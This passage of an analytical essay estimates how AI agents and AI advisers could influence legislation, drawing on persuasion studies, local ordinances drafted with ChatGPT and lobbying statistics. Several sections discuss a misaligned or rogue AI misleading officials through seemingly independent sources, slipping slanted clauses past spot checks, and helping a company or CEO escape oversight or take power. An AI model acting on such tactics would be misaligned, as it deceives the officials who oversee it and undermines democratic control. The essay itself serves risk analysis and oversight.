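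AI may still make persuasion cheaper. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), an earlier paper by Chen, Kalla and others, used simulations to estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with AI, including the cost of reaching people, and $100 with ordinary campaign methods. But the paper also concludes that it is hard to get large numbers of people to talk to a chatbot.

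### From a conversation to a vote

The effect of a persuasion campaign on public opinion is roughly a product of three numbers:

Change in opinion = share of voters who have the conversation × persuasion effect × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose an agent wants support for a bill in a state with 3 million registered voters, of whom 2 million will vote in the next election. It texts a million of them about ten months before the election. The reply rate below is close to Wisconsin's, the share who keep talking is Vector Political's higher figure, and the persuasion effect and its decay are close to the experimental results. The last two assumptions below are guesses.

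| Step | Assumption | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The agent texts a third of registered voters | 1,000,000 |
| Reply | 1% answer | 10,000 |
| Willingness to listen | 20% of those keep talking | 2,000 |
| Persuasion | Support rises by 20 points | 400 |
| Durability | 15% of the effect lasts until the election | 60 |
| Opposing messages | The other side's agent cancels half of it | 30 |
| Turnout | Two thirds of these people vote | 20 |

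A 20-point effect in conversation therefore yields 20 votes out of 2 million, or 0.001%. If ten times as many people replied, the agent would gain 200 votes. If it sent its texts in the last week and nearly all the effect survived, it would gain about 130. Any plausible change to one assumption still leaves the result tiny, because the first three steps remove 99.8% of the people the agent texted.

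The example leaves out some ways persuasion could spread. People who change their minds may talk to their families, and a journalist may repeat an argument that worked well in the texts. The example also assumes that people who reply to a political text are as easy to persuade as paid participants. Those who reply may be harder to persuade, since people who like discussing politics tend to have firmer opinions. Ethan Porter, who studies disinformation at George Washington University, told The Spokesman-Review that outside experiments it would be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots".

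### What a widely used assistant could do

An AI could persuade many more people if voters already talked to it every day. Suppose half the state's registered voters use the same assistant, and it runs a hidden campaign like the one Velez and colleagues tested. A 1-point shift among 1.5 million users would be 15,000 people, or half a point across the state. The texting campaign had persuaded only 400 people before any of the effect faded. Fading would also matter less, because the assistant could keep repeating its message.

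An assistant that argued openly could have a larger effect, but only on people who raised the subject. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. The same share of registered voters in the example state would be 240,000 people. If all of them had a full persuasive conversation on the relevant issue, and support among them rose by 20 points, statewide support would rise by 1.6 points.

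That is close to an upper limit at present, because it treats all chatbots as one and assumes each conversation turns into an argument. Bode and Groome describe research showing that most people ask chatbots for political facts, such as the date of an election, rather than opinions. Anthropic found that users asked for a voting recommendation in only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. These habits could change quickly, and the limit would rise with them. If a quarter of voters asked an assistant what to think about a bill, the same effect would move opinion by 5 points.

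Most lobbying agents could not use a popular AI assistant to persuade voters, because the company that runs the assistant decides what it argues for. A client agent working for that company might be able to, as might a rogue agent that was the model behind the assistant. Either would leave evidence in millions of conversations. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, and people noticed almost immediately. A subtler campaign would be harder to spot, but outsiders could find it by asking the assistant the same questions every week and comparing the answers.

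Other lobbies can try to influence what assistants read. A study described in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* found that chatbots gave a more coherent account of the Republican economic message than of the Democratic one. It concluded that models are more likely to repeat a message clearly when campaign material, official records and news coverage all frame it the same way. An agent could easily help a lobby publish consistent material, but it could not make newspapers repeat it. The study did not measure whether the chatbots' answers changed anyone's mind.

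### Whether legislators notice

Even if opinion really shifts, lawmakers have to notice the shift before they can respond to it. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it would usually miss a shift of half a point or even 1.6 points. Most legislators also have no reliable polling of their own districts on most bills.

Legislators may also not want to know what voters think. Kalla and Porter offered 2,346 American legislators free access to estimates of their constituents' opinions on major policies (*Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, 2021). Only 11% looked, despite repeated efforts to interest them, and those who did were no better afterwards at judging their constituents' opinions. If legislators ignore accurate information about what voters already think, an agent that changes voters' minds may not change the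 law.

Daniel Butler and David Nickerson, however, gave randomly chosen legislators in New Mexico the results of a survey of their own districts on a spending proposal, and those legislators were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. The survey concerned a single proposal that was about to come to a vote, which may explain why it had an effect when a general collection of estimates did not. An agent could do the same by paying for a proper poll just before a vote, and in a district that already agreed with its principal, it would not need to persuade voters first.

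Gilens and Page's figures allow a rough estimate of how much opinion affects policy. Each additional percentage point of support among affluent Americans was associated with an increase of about 0.45 points in the chance of a policy change. If this relationship is causal, a hidden campaign that shifted their support by half a point would raise a proposal's chance by about 0.2 points, and a shift of 1.6 points would raise it by about 0.7. The study's estimate for average citizens is too unreliable for this calculation.

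Small shifts can matter more through elections. Half a point of the vote would decide a very close race, and one seat can decide which party controls a chamber. But changing someone's opinion on one bill rarely changes which candidate they vote for. Ballot measures avoid this problem because voters decide the policy themselves. AI persuasion of voters probably has its best chance of changing law in a close ballot measure on an unfamiliar subject, if enough voters will talk to the AI.

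### Asking voters to act

An agent may have more influence if it asks the people it talks with to take political action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of 14,779 people by many of the same researchers, conversations with AI raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The effects on opinions and actions were unrelated, so a conversation that changes minds may be a poor way to get signatures. The dense, factual style that works best for changing opinions was less effective at getting people to act.

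Suppose the agent texts all 60,000 voters in one state legislative district. At the rates in the example, 600 reply, 120 keep talking, and about 24 more people sign than otherwise would have. That is far too small a change in the district's opinion to notice, but 24 messages from constituents might be enough to influence their legislator, judging by Bergan's experiments in New Hampshire and Michigan.

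This probably holds only for bills that get little attention. Signing a petition also takes less effort than making a phone call, and the agent would have to pay for 60,000 texts in each district to get those 24 names. But the names would belong to real constituents, and an aide who doubted them could call one to check.

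## Influence through AI that advises officials and drafts law

AI might gain more influence over law by advising officials than by lobbying them. A lobbying agent outside government has to compete for an official's attention, but an AI assistant doesn't, because the official has chosen to consult it. The sceptics' evidence that most lobbying fails is compatible with this view, because it is about outsiders.

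Research on human lobbying gives the idea some support. In the 98-issue study, having more high-level allies in government predicted success much better than spending more on lobbying. An outside lobby has to find officials who already like its proposal, but a widely used AI adviser could affect which proposals officials like. It would also supply the research and draft text that make lobbyists useful to legislators in Hall and Deardorff's theory.

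But an AI adviser has less power than an ally in office. It can suggest, for example, that a committee chair schedule a vote, but it can't schedule one itself. The finding about allies therefore probably overstates what an adviser could achieve.

### How officials use AI now

*From Shadow to Institutional AI* (Rey, 2026) cites preliminary figures from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a worldwide association of parliaments, in which 88% of parliaments report using AI. A survey reported by The Economist (2026) found that 44% of staff in American state legislatures used AI for work in 2025, up from 20% a year earlier. Many state legislators have nobody else to consult. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, where legislators have no full-time staff, uses AI for policy research, emails, speeches and writing legislation.

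Hulse's account comes from a Washington Post investigation, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). Both chambers of Congress let staff use chatbots for official work. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot, and staff use about half of them. One aide uses Copilot to write amendments to spending bills, and his subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and questions for them. In the summer of 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary that still contained the words "Claude responded". Luna was not embarrassed and said that most staff use AI.

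Much of this work is clerical, and an AI adviser that only formatted spreadsheets would have no political influence. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) describes two years of ChatGPT logs that reporters obtained from cities in Washington state. The logs mostly showed mundane tasks, such as formatting spreadsheets and softening the tone of emails.

The legal scholar Mauro Zamboni distinguishes gathering and organising knowledge for a legislature, which AI can help with, from legislative judgment, which belongs to elected people (Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026)). The distinction is sensible but hard to keep in practice. For example, suggesting witnesses counts as gathering knowledge, but a committee that hears from five industry engineers and no patients will probably judge a bill differently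 from one that also hears from patients.

### Drafts that take longer to fix than to write

Members of the House usually take their ideas for bills to the Office of Legislative Counsel, whose non-partisan lawyers turn them into legal text. *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (Politico, August 2026) reported that congressional offices and outside groups were sending the office a large number of AI-written proposals, many of them full of errors. According to *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026), a person who had advised the office on AI told Politico that the lawyers there spent more time fixing such drafts than they would need to write the bills themselves. This is one anonymous person's judgement, and nobody has published a measurement.

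The office had little time to spare. In the 2023–24 Congress, it prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three for every bill members introduced, and 21,484 amendments. It now has 78 attorneys, 58% of whom have less than ten years' service. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes the AI drafts as the latest strain on an institution that has been losing capacity for decades.

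The large volume of AI-drafted bills has probably given AI little influence so far, because experienced lawyers rewrite the text. AI drafting could still help lobbyists, who can now bring a legislator's office a full draft where they might once have brought a two-page memo. The lawyers check whether a bill does what its sponsor wants, not whether the sponsor should want it, so a competently drafted favour to an industry would get through. The more time they spend removing references to laws that do not exist, the less time they have to notice an odd definition.

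Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator, told McQue that a lobbyist could use AI to write an amendment and give it directly to a committee chair, and that the amendment might then pass without a lawyer reading it. She did not know of a case where this had happened.

### A city manager who kept saying yes

The most detailed record of AI helping to write law comes from Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people. For Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), Steven Hsieh asked more than 120 local governments for transcripts of chatbot sessions used in drafting laws. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, provided his whole ChatGPT history, 1,974 sessions over nearly three years.

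In December 2025 Spell gave ChatGPT data-centre rules proposed in another Georgia county and asked it to rewrite them for Kingsland. It produced a draft in under a minute. The council passed the ordinance 3–0 in March, after one member praised the work and said they did not know who had done it.

Hampton (2026) reports in *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* that the ordinance restricted large data centres to two kinds of industrial zone, one of which does not exist in Kingsland. The city also held no public hearing, which Georgia law requires before zoning decisions, though Spell maintains that this decision may not have needed one. Spell learned of the problem in April from a member of a local river conservation group. The council later rescinded the ordinance, as Downing (2026) reports in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*.

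A second ordinance, on preventing dirty water from flowing back into the mains, illustrates influence better. ChatGPT offered to turn Spell's draft into a full ordinance, then add a resolution on fees, then write a guide for staff. Spell answered "yes" each time, and within two weeks the city adopted the package with hardly any changes, according to Hampton. The city's water superintendent said that one of the fees, $25 a year, should have been a one-time charge.

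Spell accepted three suggestions in a row from ChatGPT, and they were then enacted within two weeks, which would be a success for a human lobbyist. But Spell had chosen the subject, and nothing suggests that ChatGPT was trying to get water fees into law. It offers to do more at the end of many conversations, whatever they are about.

Other Kingsland documents were edited even less. According to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), ChatGPT wrote an anti-discrimination policy from one prompt, and the city passed it four days later with only the contact details changed. Spell says that a person reviews every ordinance. Kingsland is one small city whose manager was unusually willing to share his records, so this case doesn't show how common the practice is.

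### Similar cases abroad

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, wanted to stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters, so he asked ChatGPT to write an ordinance. He presented the text unchanged, without telling his colleagues where it came from, and they passed it (Jeantet and Savarese (2023), in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*).

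European Parliament staff increasingly see AI-written amendments, some of which cite laws that do not exist. In one case, an AI tool gave a member wrong legal advice, and legal experts needed two days to show that it was wrong, according to TechCentral.ie's *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* (2026). A large parliament can spare that much expert time for one error, but probably not for hundreds.

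Small countries have more reason than larger ones to use AI for drafting laws, but they are less able to check its work. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026) describes a chronic shortage of legislative drafters and notes that Caribbean laws are not readily available online. A model that cannot find Jamaica's statutes may well fill the gaps with rules from larger countries, which would give those countries some influence over Jamaican law even if nobody lobbied for it.

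### Influence without a goal

An AI system can affect policy even if it has no goals. If 500 towns ask the same model to draft data centre rules, many will probably get similar size limits and exemptions. Towns with no view on the right limit will keep the suggested one, which could create a national standard that nobody debated.

This influence benefits whoever wrote the text the model learned from or was given. Kingsland's ordinance began as another county's proposal. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told McQue that models trained on existing laws may pull new ones towards past practice, which would add a little to the status quo advantage. A lobby could also use this tendency by publishing model bills on every subject it cares about, with clear explanations that an AI assistant would probably find and copy. An AI lobbying agent could do this cheaply and openly, though its opponents could do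 the same.

Chatbots also tend to agree with the person using them. Priestley points out that legislators are often building a case for something they already want to pass. An assistant that supplies only supporting evidence would make them more confident in their position without changing it.

Models also have political leanings of their own. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of different groups of Americans. Models trained on human feedback tended to answer like liberal, well-educated and well-off people. But such tests can mislead. In 2024 Paul Röttger and colleagues showed that models' answers to a popular political questionnaire changed when the researchers reworded the questions or let the models reply freely instead of choosing an option. Developers have since tried to reduce political bias, so neither result is a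 good guide to any particular current model.

It is less clear how much of a model's slant passes to the person using it. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. These participants' posts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned towards that side.

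The eight-week hidden persuasion campaign by Velez and colleagues had much less effect, partly because its subject rarely came up. An assistant that helps an aide write a tax bill does not have this problem, since the whole conversation is about tax. But the aide may be harder to persuade, because the aide has a boss, a party and usually some knowledge of tax, while most people writing a post about social media have little at stake.

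The House's version of Copilot refuses to criticise parties or politicians. This prevents embarrassing press releases, but it would not stop a slanted definition of "small business" from getting into a bill.

### Whether models push aims of their own

There is very little evidence on whether models steer legislation towards goals that nobody gave them. Priestley wondered whether an AI system would play down the risks of AI, and was surprised when it gave her data showing that AI is risky. That is mildly reassuring, but it is one legislator's impression, and a model that slanted its answers would presumably not do so on the questions she was most likely to check.

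A better test would be to have a model draft liability rules for AI and for comparable products, such as medical devices, several hundred times each. Lawyers who did not know the purpose of the test could then judge whether the AI rules were consistently more lenient. A clear difference would show that the drafts favored AI developers, which matters more to a legislature than why they did. It would not show that the model had a goal, because its training text might contain more industry arguments about AI.

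AI companies care a great deal about AI law, and Priestley considers it a serious concern that a company could adjust its model's answers to suit its policy interests. As with the assistants that voters use, this route to influence is open mainly to the few companies that run the assistants. It would also suit a rogue agent unusually well, because if the model behind an official's assistant had a goal of its own, it would not need money, allies or meetings to pursue it.

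### If a trusted adviser were misaligned

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post on LessWrong, considers AI systems far more capable than today's, which outperform people at every job that can be done remotely. It assumes that such a system wants officials to believe certain false things, either because somebody tampered with its training or because it seeks power. The argument runs roughly as follows:

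1. Officials will rely on the system because it is nearly always right, and those who distrust it will work more slowly and lose ground to those who don't.
2. It will also advise their staff, write think-tank reports and draft constituents' emails, so a false claim will seem to have several independent sources.
3. It will decide what they read and how to summarise it, so it can mislead them by leaving things out.
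4. It needs to succeed on only a few decisions, while officials would have to be suspicious all the time.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a colleague is disloyal. Three sources then say the colleague is disloyal, and each is three times as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false. If the sources are independent, Bayes' theorem raises the chance to 75%. If all three are repeating the same AI system, they count as one source, and the chance should rise only to 25%. An official who did not know they shared an origin would be badly overconfident, even after reasoning carefully.

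A commenter replied that governments already live with misaligned advisers. Technical experts exaggerate threats in their own fields and have political biases, and politicians trust them too much or too little, but this has not destroyed any democracies. The commenter also asked what catastrophic belief an AI adviser could instil that a human one could not. The post's author answered that human advisers rarely reach many decision-makers at once, and that officials have so far done most of the important thinking themselves. The harm might also come from many decisions that would each be tolerable alone.

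The two ended up with fairly similar views. The commenter agreed that officials would be strongly tempted to defer to a system that capable, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for it. If so, experiments on how well AI argues would miss most of the effect, and forecasters would learn more from how often officials accept advice without checking it, as Spell did with the water fees. Another commenter gave a British example, in which police banned Israeli fans from a football match, citing an earlier team visit that AI had made up, and the local police chief resigned.

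The post is less convincing on whether anyone would expose the lie. It compares officials with tobacco executives, who kept insisting that smoking was safe. But those executives' companies all profited from the same falsehood, whereas many legislators would gain from showing that a rival had believed something an AI made up. Legislators would be much less help in exposing the lie if they all relied on the same AI.

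### Governments that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of government without any AI system scheming to take it. States serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff the bureaucracy and serve in the army and police. Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. When a state needs its citizens less, it can become less responsive to them. For example, a government that lives on oil revenue instead of taxes has less reason to listen to its citizens.

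AI could weaken governments' need for their citizens in every country. If AI systems produce most of the wealth, they will also generate much of the tax revenue, and software could take over much of the administration and security work. Elections would continue, but politicians might ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. The law could become so complicated that nobody could understand it without AI. Each step would have an ordinary motive, such as saving money or keeping up with a rival country.

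The evidence from Congress and Kingsland fits the argument's claim that politicians ask AI for advice, but it does not show that any government has come to need its citizens less. Voting may also protect people better than the argument suggests. Pensioners in many democracies pay relatively little income tax and do no military service, but governments are careful not to offend them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the right to vote depends on the state needing its people, and that pensioners are safe only while most other citizens are needed.

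*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Slower progress would give legislatures time to notice what they were handing over to AI. If such a scenario came about, outside lobbying would matter less, because letters and polls work only on officials who need voters. A lobby would then do best to influence the AI systems that advise the government.

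### What would limit an AI adviser

Errors are currently the main limit on this influence, because an official who has once cited a nonexistent law will probably check the next citation. This protection weakens as the tools improve, since fewer mistakes would make ordinances better but give people less reason to read them closely. Spell used a free account, which does not usually include OpenAI's best models, and a better model might well have noticed that Kingsland has no heavy industrial zone.

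House guidance requires human review and allows AI to help write legislation but not to finalise it. Most of the staff who spoke to the Post did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which they had been enforced. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office goes further, with compulsory training and unannounced spot checks.

Spot checks would often miss an AI adviser's slant. Suppose an assistant helps one office draft 1,000 provisions and slants ten of them. If staff closely check 5% of the provisions and notice the slant in half of the slanted ones they check, they have about a 22% chance of catching at least one. Across 50 such offices, staff would catch about a dozen of the 500 slanted provisions. The wide use that makes an adviser influential would therefore also make it likely that someone noticed a slanted provision. But each case would look like an ordinary mistake unless someone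 compared them.

Comparing rival models could reveal some bias. Congressional staff can choose between products from several companies, and an opponent's agent could read a draft and object to a suspicious clause. This works less well if the models learned the same bias from similar text, and it would fail where a government puts everyone on one system. Virginia's governor ordered all state agencies to use a single company's AI tool to review their regulations, according to McQue, and Mauritius has built one AI portal for its National Assembly. A parliament with its own system can keep its data private and get answers from its own records, but a flaw in the system would affect every office. The LessWrong post recommends making it hard for copies of a model across a government to coordinate, for example by not giving them a large shared memory.

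Rules on disclosing AI use vary widely. Since 2024, the European Parliament has required its staff to say when they use AI, but its members don't have to for speeches or amendments. Chile's Chamber of Deputies labels every institutional document with a colour showing how much AI contributed, and nobody may cite a fully automated one as an official source. In Fulton County, Georgia, two commissioners argued in September 2026 over agenda items that one of them said AI had wholly or partly drafted (WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* (2026)).

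Saved transcripts show what an official asked for and which suggestions came from the AI, while a label shows only that AI wrote something. Hsieh used transcripts to trace Kingsland's fee resolution to an offer from ChatGPT. Few officials hand them over. Of the other local governments Hsieh asked, some refused, citing legal privilege, many were still searching, and a handful sent screenshots of a few sessions.

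## How large the influence could be in numbers

Nobody has measured how often AI lobbying agents win, so any estimate has to start from human lobbying. The most useful figures come from the 98-issue study, which estimated how much a large advantage in resources changed a side's chances of winning. The calculations below assume that AI agents give their side the same advantage. They illustrate what the human record would imply, and several of their assumptions are doubtful.

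### Twenty attempts

In the study, a challenger with few resources relative to its opponents had a 17% chance of getting at least modest change within two years, and a challenger with plenty had a 32% chance. Defenders had a 76% chance of keeping the existing policy if they had few resources and a 94% chance if they had plenty.

| Twenty attempts | Expected wins with few resources | Expected wins with many |
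|---|---|---|
| To change policy | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| To block a change | 15.2 | 18.8 |

A large advantage therefore gives a challenger about three extra wins and a defender nearly four. Even an advantage this large would be hard for outsiders to detect. If a poor and a rich challenger each made 20 attempts, the poor one would win at least as often about one time in six, just by luck.

The true gain could be much smaller or larger. If we hold the poor challenger's chance at 17%, the study's margin of error gives a range of 0.4 to 6.3 extra wins. The four-year results imply only about 0.3. Kang's estimates from energy policy are lower still. They imply that even if AI made all lobbying ten times cheaper, a coalition would have to lobby on about 770 proposals to get one extra win. Kang included many proposals that Congress hardly considered, so the 98-issue figures are a better guide to issues already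 under serious consideration.

AI agents would also probably supply only part of the advantage. The study's resource index averages ten measures, including campaign contributions, members, former officials and business assets. Cheap labour can plausibly substitute for four of them: in-house lobbyists, hired lobbyists, lobbying expenditure and the number of subjects a side can cover. If those four account for 40% of the effect, a challenger's chance of success rises from 17% to about 22%, or one extra law in 20 attempts, and a defender's rises from 76% to about 86%, or two extra blocked proposals in 20 attempts.

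### Several laws, or just one

Lasting power usually takes more than one law. Suppose an AI company needs three laws to escape outside control: one that limits who may inspect its systems, one that protects it from lawsuits, and one that stops states from making their own rules. If the outcomes are independent, a poor challenger with a 17% chance on each law has about a 0.5% chance of winning all three, and a rich challenger with a 32% chance on each has about a 3.3% chance. To have an even chance of winning all three, the company would need about a 79% chance on each.

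The company then has to keep the laws. If opponents seriously attack a given law in every two-year Congress, a company with a 76% chance of defending it each time has a 6% chance of still having it after 20 years. If the chance of defending it is 94% each time, the chance of still having it after 20 years is 54%. A company with a large advantage throughout would therefore have about a 17% chance of winning a given law and keeping it for 20 years, and about a 0.5% chance of doing so with all three.

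This calculation is probably too pessimistic about keeping laws. In the 98-issue study, policy changed on 30 issues in the first two years, but on only ten of the remaining 68 in the next two. A policy that survives one serious attack seems safer afterwards. Still, the calculation suggests that an agent might contribute most to lasting power by defending laws its side already has, because a moderate advantage in each fight adds up over many fights.

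The chance of success is much higher when one success is enough. A developer might need only one friendly jurisdiction in which to base a software-controlled company. If the developer tries in ten jurisdictions, with a 17% chance in each, the chance of at least one success is about 84%. With a 32% chance in each, it is about 98%.

Here, the number of attempts matters more than how good each one is. A side that could afford to lobby in only one place would have a 17% chance of success. If agents let it lobby in ten places, its chance of succeeding at least once would rise to 84%, even if they were no better at lobbying. But a friendly law in one state may not have much effect elsewhere, and Congress could override it.

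### How the assumptions bias the results

These calculations treat each attempt as independent, but the same election or scandal can affect all of them. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of success in a favourable political climate and a 4% chance in an unfavourable one, and each climate occurs half the time. The average chance is still 17%, but assuming independence overstates the chance of at least one success in ten jurisdictions (84% rather than 65%) and understates the chance of winning all three laws (0.5% rather than 1.4%).

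They also assume that resources caused the difference in success. The figures could be too high if lobbies put more effort into issues they expected to win, or too low if they put more into issues where they were in trouble. The figures also leave out any help that resources gave in attracting government allies, which makes them too low.

Modest change counted as success, and 13 of the 30 policies that changed within two years changed only modestly. A challenger that needed significant change would expect to win roughly 1.9 of 20 attempts with few resources and 3.6 with many. The distinction matters a lot for a goal such as legal personhood for AI, but little for a client that would accept a small exemption.

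The figures are also for the US federal government. State legislatures pass a larger share of their bills and have fewer staff, so a challenger might do better there. In the European Union, 76% would be far too high an estimate of a defender's chance once the Commission had made a proposal.

And if opponents get equally good agents, the expected number of wins hardly changes, because the figures depend on relative resources.

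### Estimates for each kind of agent

The table applies these figures to client, open-ended and rogue agents, and to AI advisers used across a government. The ranges are judgements, and those for rogue agents and advisers have the least evidence.

| | Plausible influence | Binding limit | What would raise the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client agent | One to three extra wins in 20 attempts at change, or two to four in 20 attempts to block | Officials' attention, and opponents with agents of their own | A trial in which randomly chosen bills get an agent's help and pass clearly more often |
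| Open-ended agent | Similar gains on each issue, across many more issues; at most about a 3% chance of winning three linked laws | Money, allies and permission to compromise, which its principal has to supply | Campaigns that win provisions in several states without a person choosing the bills |
| Rogue agent | An occasional altered clause, and almost no chance of a major law | It cannot openly recruit allies, and each attempt risks exposure | The discovery of altered clauses that had been law for years |
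| AI advisers across government | 18 to 59 percentage points on an issue where their advice changes the administration's position; nobody knows how often it would | Officials who check the advice or compare rival models | The same slant in drafts from many offices, passed without edits |

A rogue agent has to succeed without anyone noticing. Suppose it slips a clause into a client's draft, three people read the draft, and each has a 20% chance of spotting the clause. If the bill has a 17% chance of passing, the clause has about a 9% chance of becoming law. If the agent does this in five drafts, it can expect 0.4 successes, but there is a 96% chance that somebody spots at least one clause. These numbers are invented, and a reader who spots a clause may take it for an ordinary mistake. But the risk of exposure grows quickly with the number of attempts, so a rogue agent gains much less than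 other agents do from being able to lobby on everything.

The range for advisers comes from the 98-issue study, in which the administration's position made a difference of 18 points for challengers and 59 points for defenders. If AI advice changed that position on one issue in ten, the average effect across all issues would be about two to six points, which is no larger than a client agent's. That would be a large share of issues to change, because the administration took an active part in only about a third of them. An adviser would have far more influence than a client agent only if its advice affected the most important decisions or a large share of all decisions.

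The company that supplies the AI might also gain influence, even if it does not lobby. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides of a contest can use the most persuasive systems, whoever builds and controls those systems could gain power. Equal access would stop either side from gaining an advantage over the other, but it would not stop the supplier from gaining influence.

### If AI lies outside the range of past lobbying

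The best objection to these estimates is that they are all based on human lobbies. No human lobby has been able to work with every office at once, remember every conversation and coordinate campaigns in 50 states. Although the record of human lobbying can't show what a lobby with these abilities would achieve, it can help us estimate how much better than human lobbies an AI lobby would have to be to have an even chance of winning three linked laws.

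This is easiest to work out in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Chances of 17% and 32% correspond to odds of about 0.20 and 0.47, so a large human advantage multiplies a challenger's odds by 2.3. Raising the chance from 17% to 79% would take a multiplier of about 19, which an AI lobby would reach by compounding the human advantage about three and a half times.

| Size of the advantage, compared with a large human one | Chance of winning one law | Chance of winning all three |
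|---|---|---|
| The same | 32% | 3% |
| 1.5 times | 42% | 7% |
| 2.3 times | 58% | 20% |
| 3.5 times | 79% | 49% |

The middle rows roughly match AI's measured lead in persuasion. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, chatbots moved opinion 1.5 times as much as an advertisement on immigration and 2.3 times as much as one on the minimum wage, although the second comparison was indirect. AI's lead over elite debaters and professional canvassers was also within this range. So even if the whole lead carried over to lobbying, an AI lobby would have less than a 50% chance of winning on all three laws.

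It probably would not all carry over. Much of a rich lobby's advantage comes from things other than persuasion, such as its members and former officials. The experiments also tested survey participants rather than legislators, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* warns that changing people's opinions may not change what they do. But future systems may be much more persuasive than those tested.

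With better coordination, agents could also exceed the bound. Suppose a proposal has to pass six equally difficult stages. A 17% chance of passing overall means about a 74% chance at each stage, and a 32% chance overall means about 83%, so a large human advantage prevents about a third of the failures at each stage. To reach 79% overall, an agent would have to prevent about 85% of those failures.

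Knowing exactly what everyone wants would help, but some lobbies already know a good deal. One group in the 98-issue study began its campaign by sorting the House into 131 solid supporters, 223 solid opponents and 81 members with mixed records. It asked members what they would need to support the policy, and sent colleagues to talk to them. Winning over all 81 would have given it 212 votes, six short of a majority, so even an agent with perfect information would have had to convert six solid opponents.

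*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a LessWrong post, reports a more general reason for doubt from a friend of its author, who thought the market for power is mostly efficient. If there were an easy way to gain a lot of power, someone would probably have used it already, and people adapt to new methods and push back. This argument is weaker for a new technology, because nobody has had time to exploit it or adapt to it. The estimates above are therefore most likely to be too low in the first few years of capable agents, especially if one side has them well before the other.

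### Published forecasts

No published forecast seems to cover how often AI lobbying agents will win. Several cover much larger political outcomes, to which lobbying might contribute.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in several anonymous rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, they gave an 18% chance that AI-driven concentration of power would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if nobody took further precautions (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%). With practical and affordable precautions, the average fell to 11%. For dangerous AI capabilities, the figures were 21.5% and 12%. That category includes persuasion and political strategy, but also cyberattacks and weapons development.

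These figures provide little information about lobbying. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democracy worldwide, and different experts may have had different harms in mind. The researchers describe the results as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

These estimates also look high next to another panel's. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts gave at most a one-in-four chance that an AI-driven event would kill 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2031. The first panel gave nearly the same chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, though its threshold was a million deaths instead of 50.

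The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. The median expert expected about two, the same number as now (China and Russia). But assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian by then. Those who expected more authoritarian states mentioned surveillance, censorship and repression, which are tools of governments rather than lobbyists.

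The same panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. So these forecasters do not seem to expect the AI industry to get its way on every important policy. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this did not count because the models had already been released.

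The most direct forecast of a takeover through politics comes from *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Team members put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI itself does not take over. These are guesses, and the tenfold range shows how little evidence the team had.

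A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that an AI with merely superhuman political skill could raise the odds of such a takeover more than tenfold through subtle manipulation. The commenter thought the starting odds were so low that even a tenfold increase would leave success unlikely. They had low confidence in this guess and found the scenario more plausible if the AI was "wildly superhuman" at politics.

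Kastner, who wrote the scenario, thinks an AI with only the political skill of the best humans might be enough if it also knew what everyone wanted and could coordinate its influence over all of them. The chief executive in the scenario also starts from a position of power, unlike most lobbying clients.

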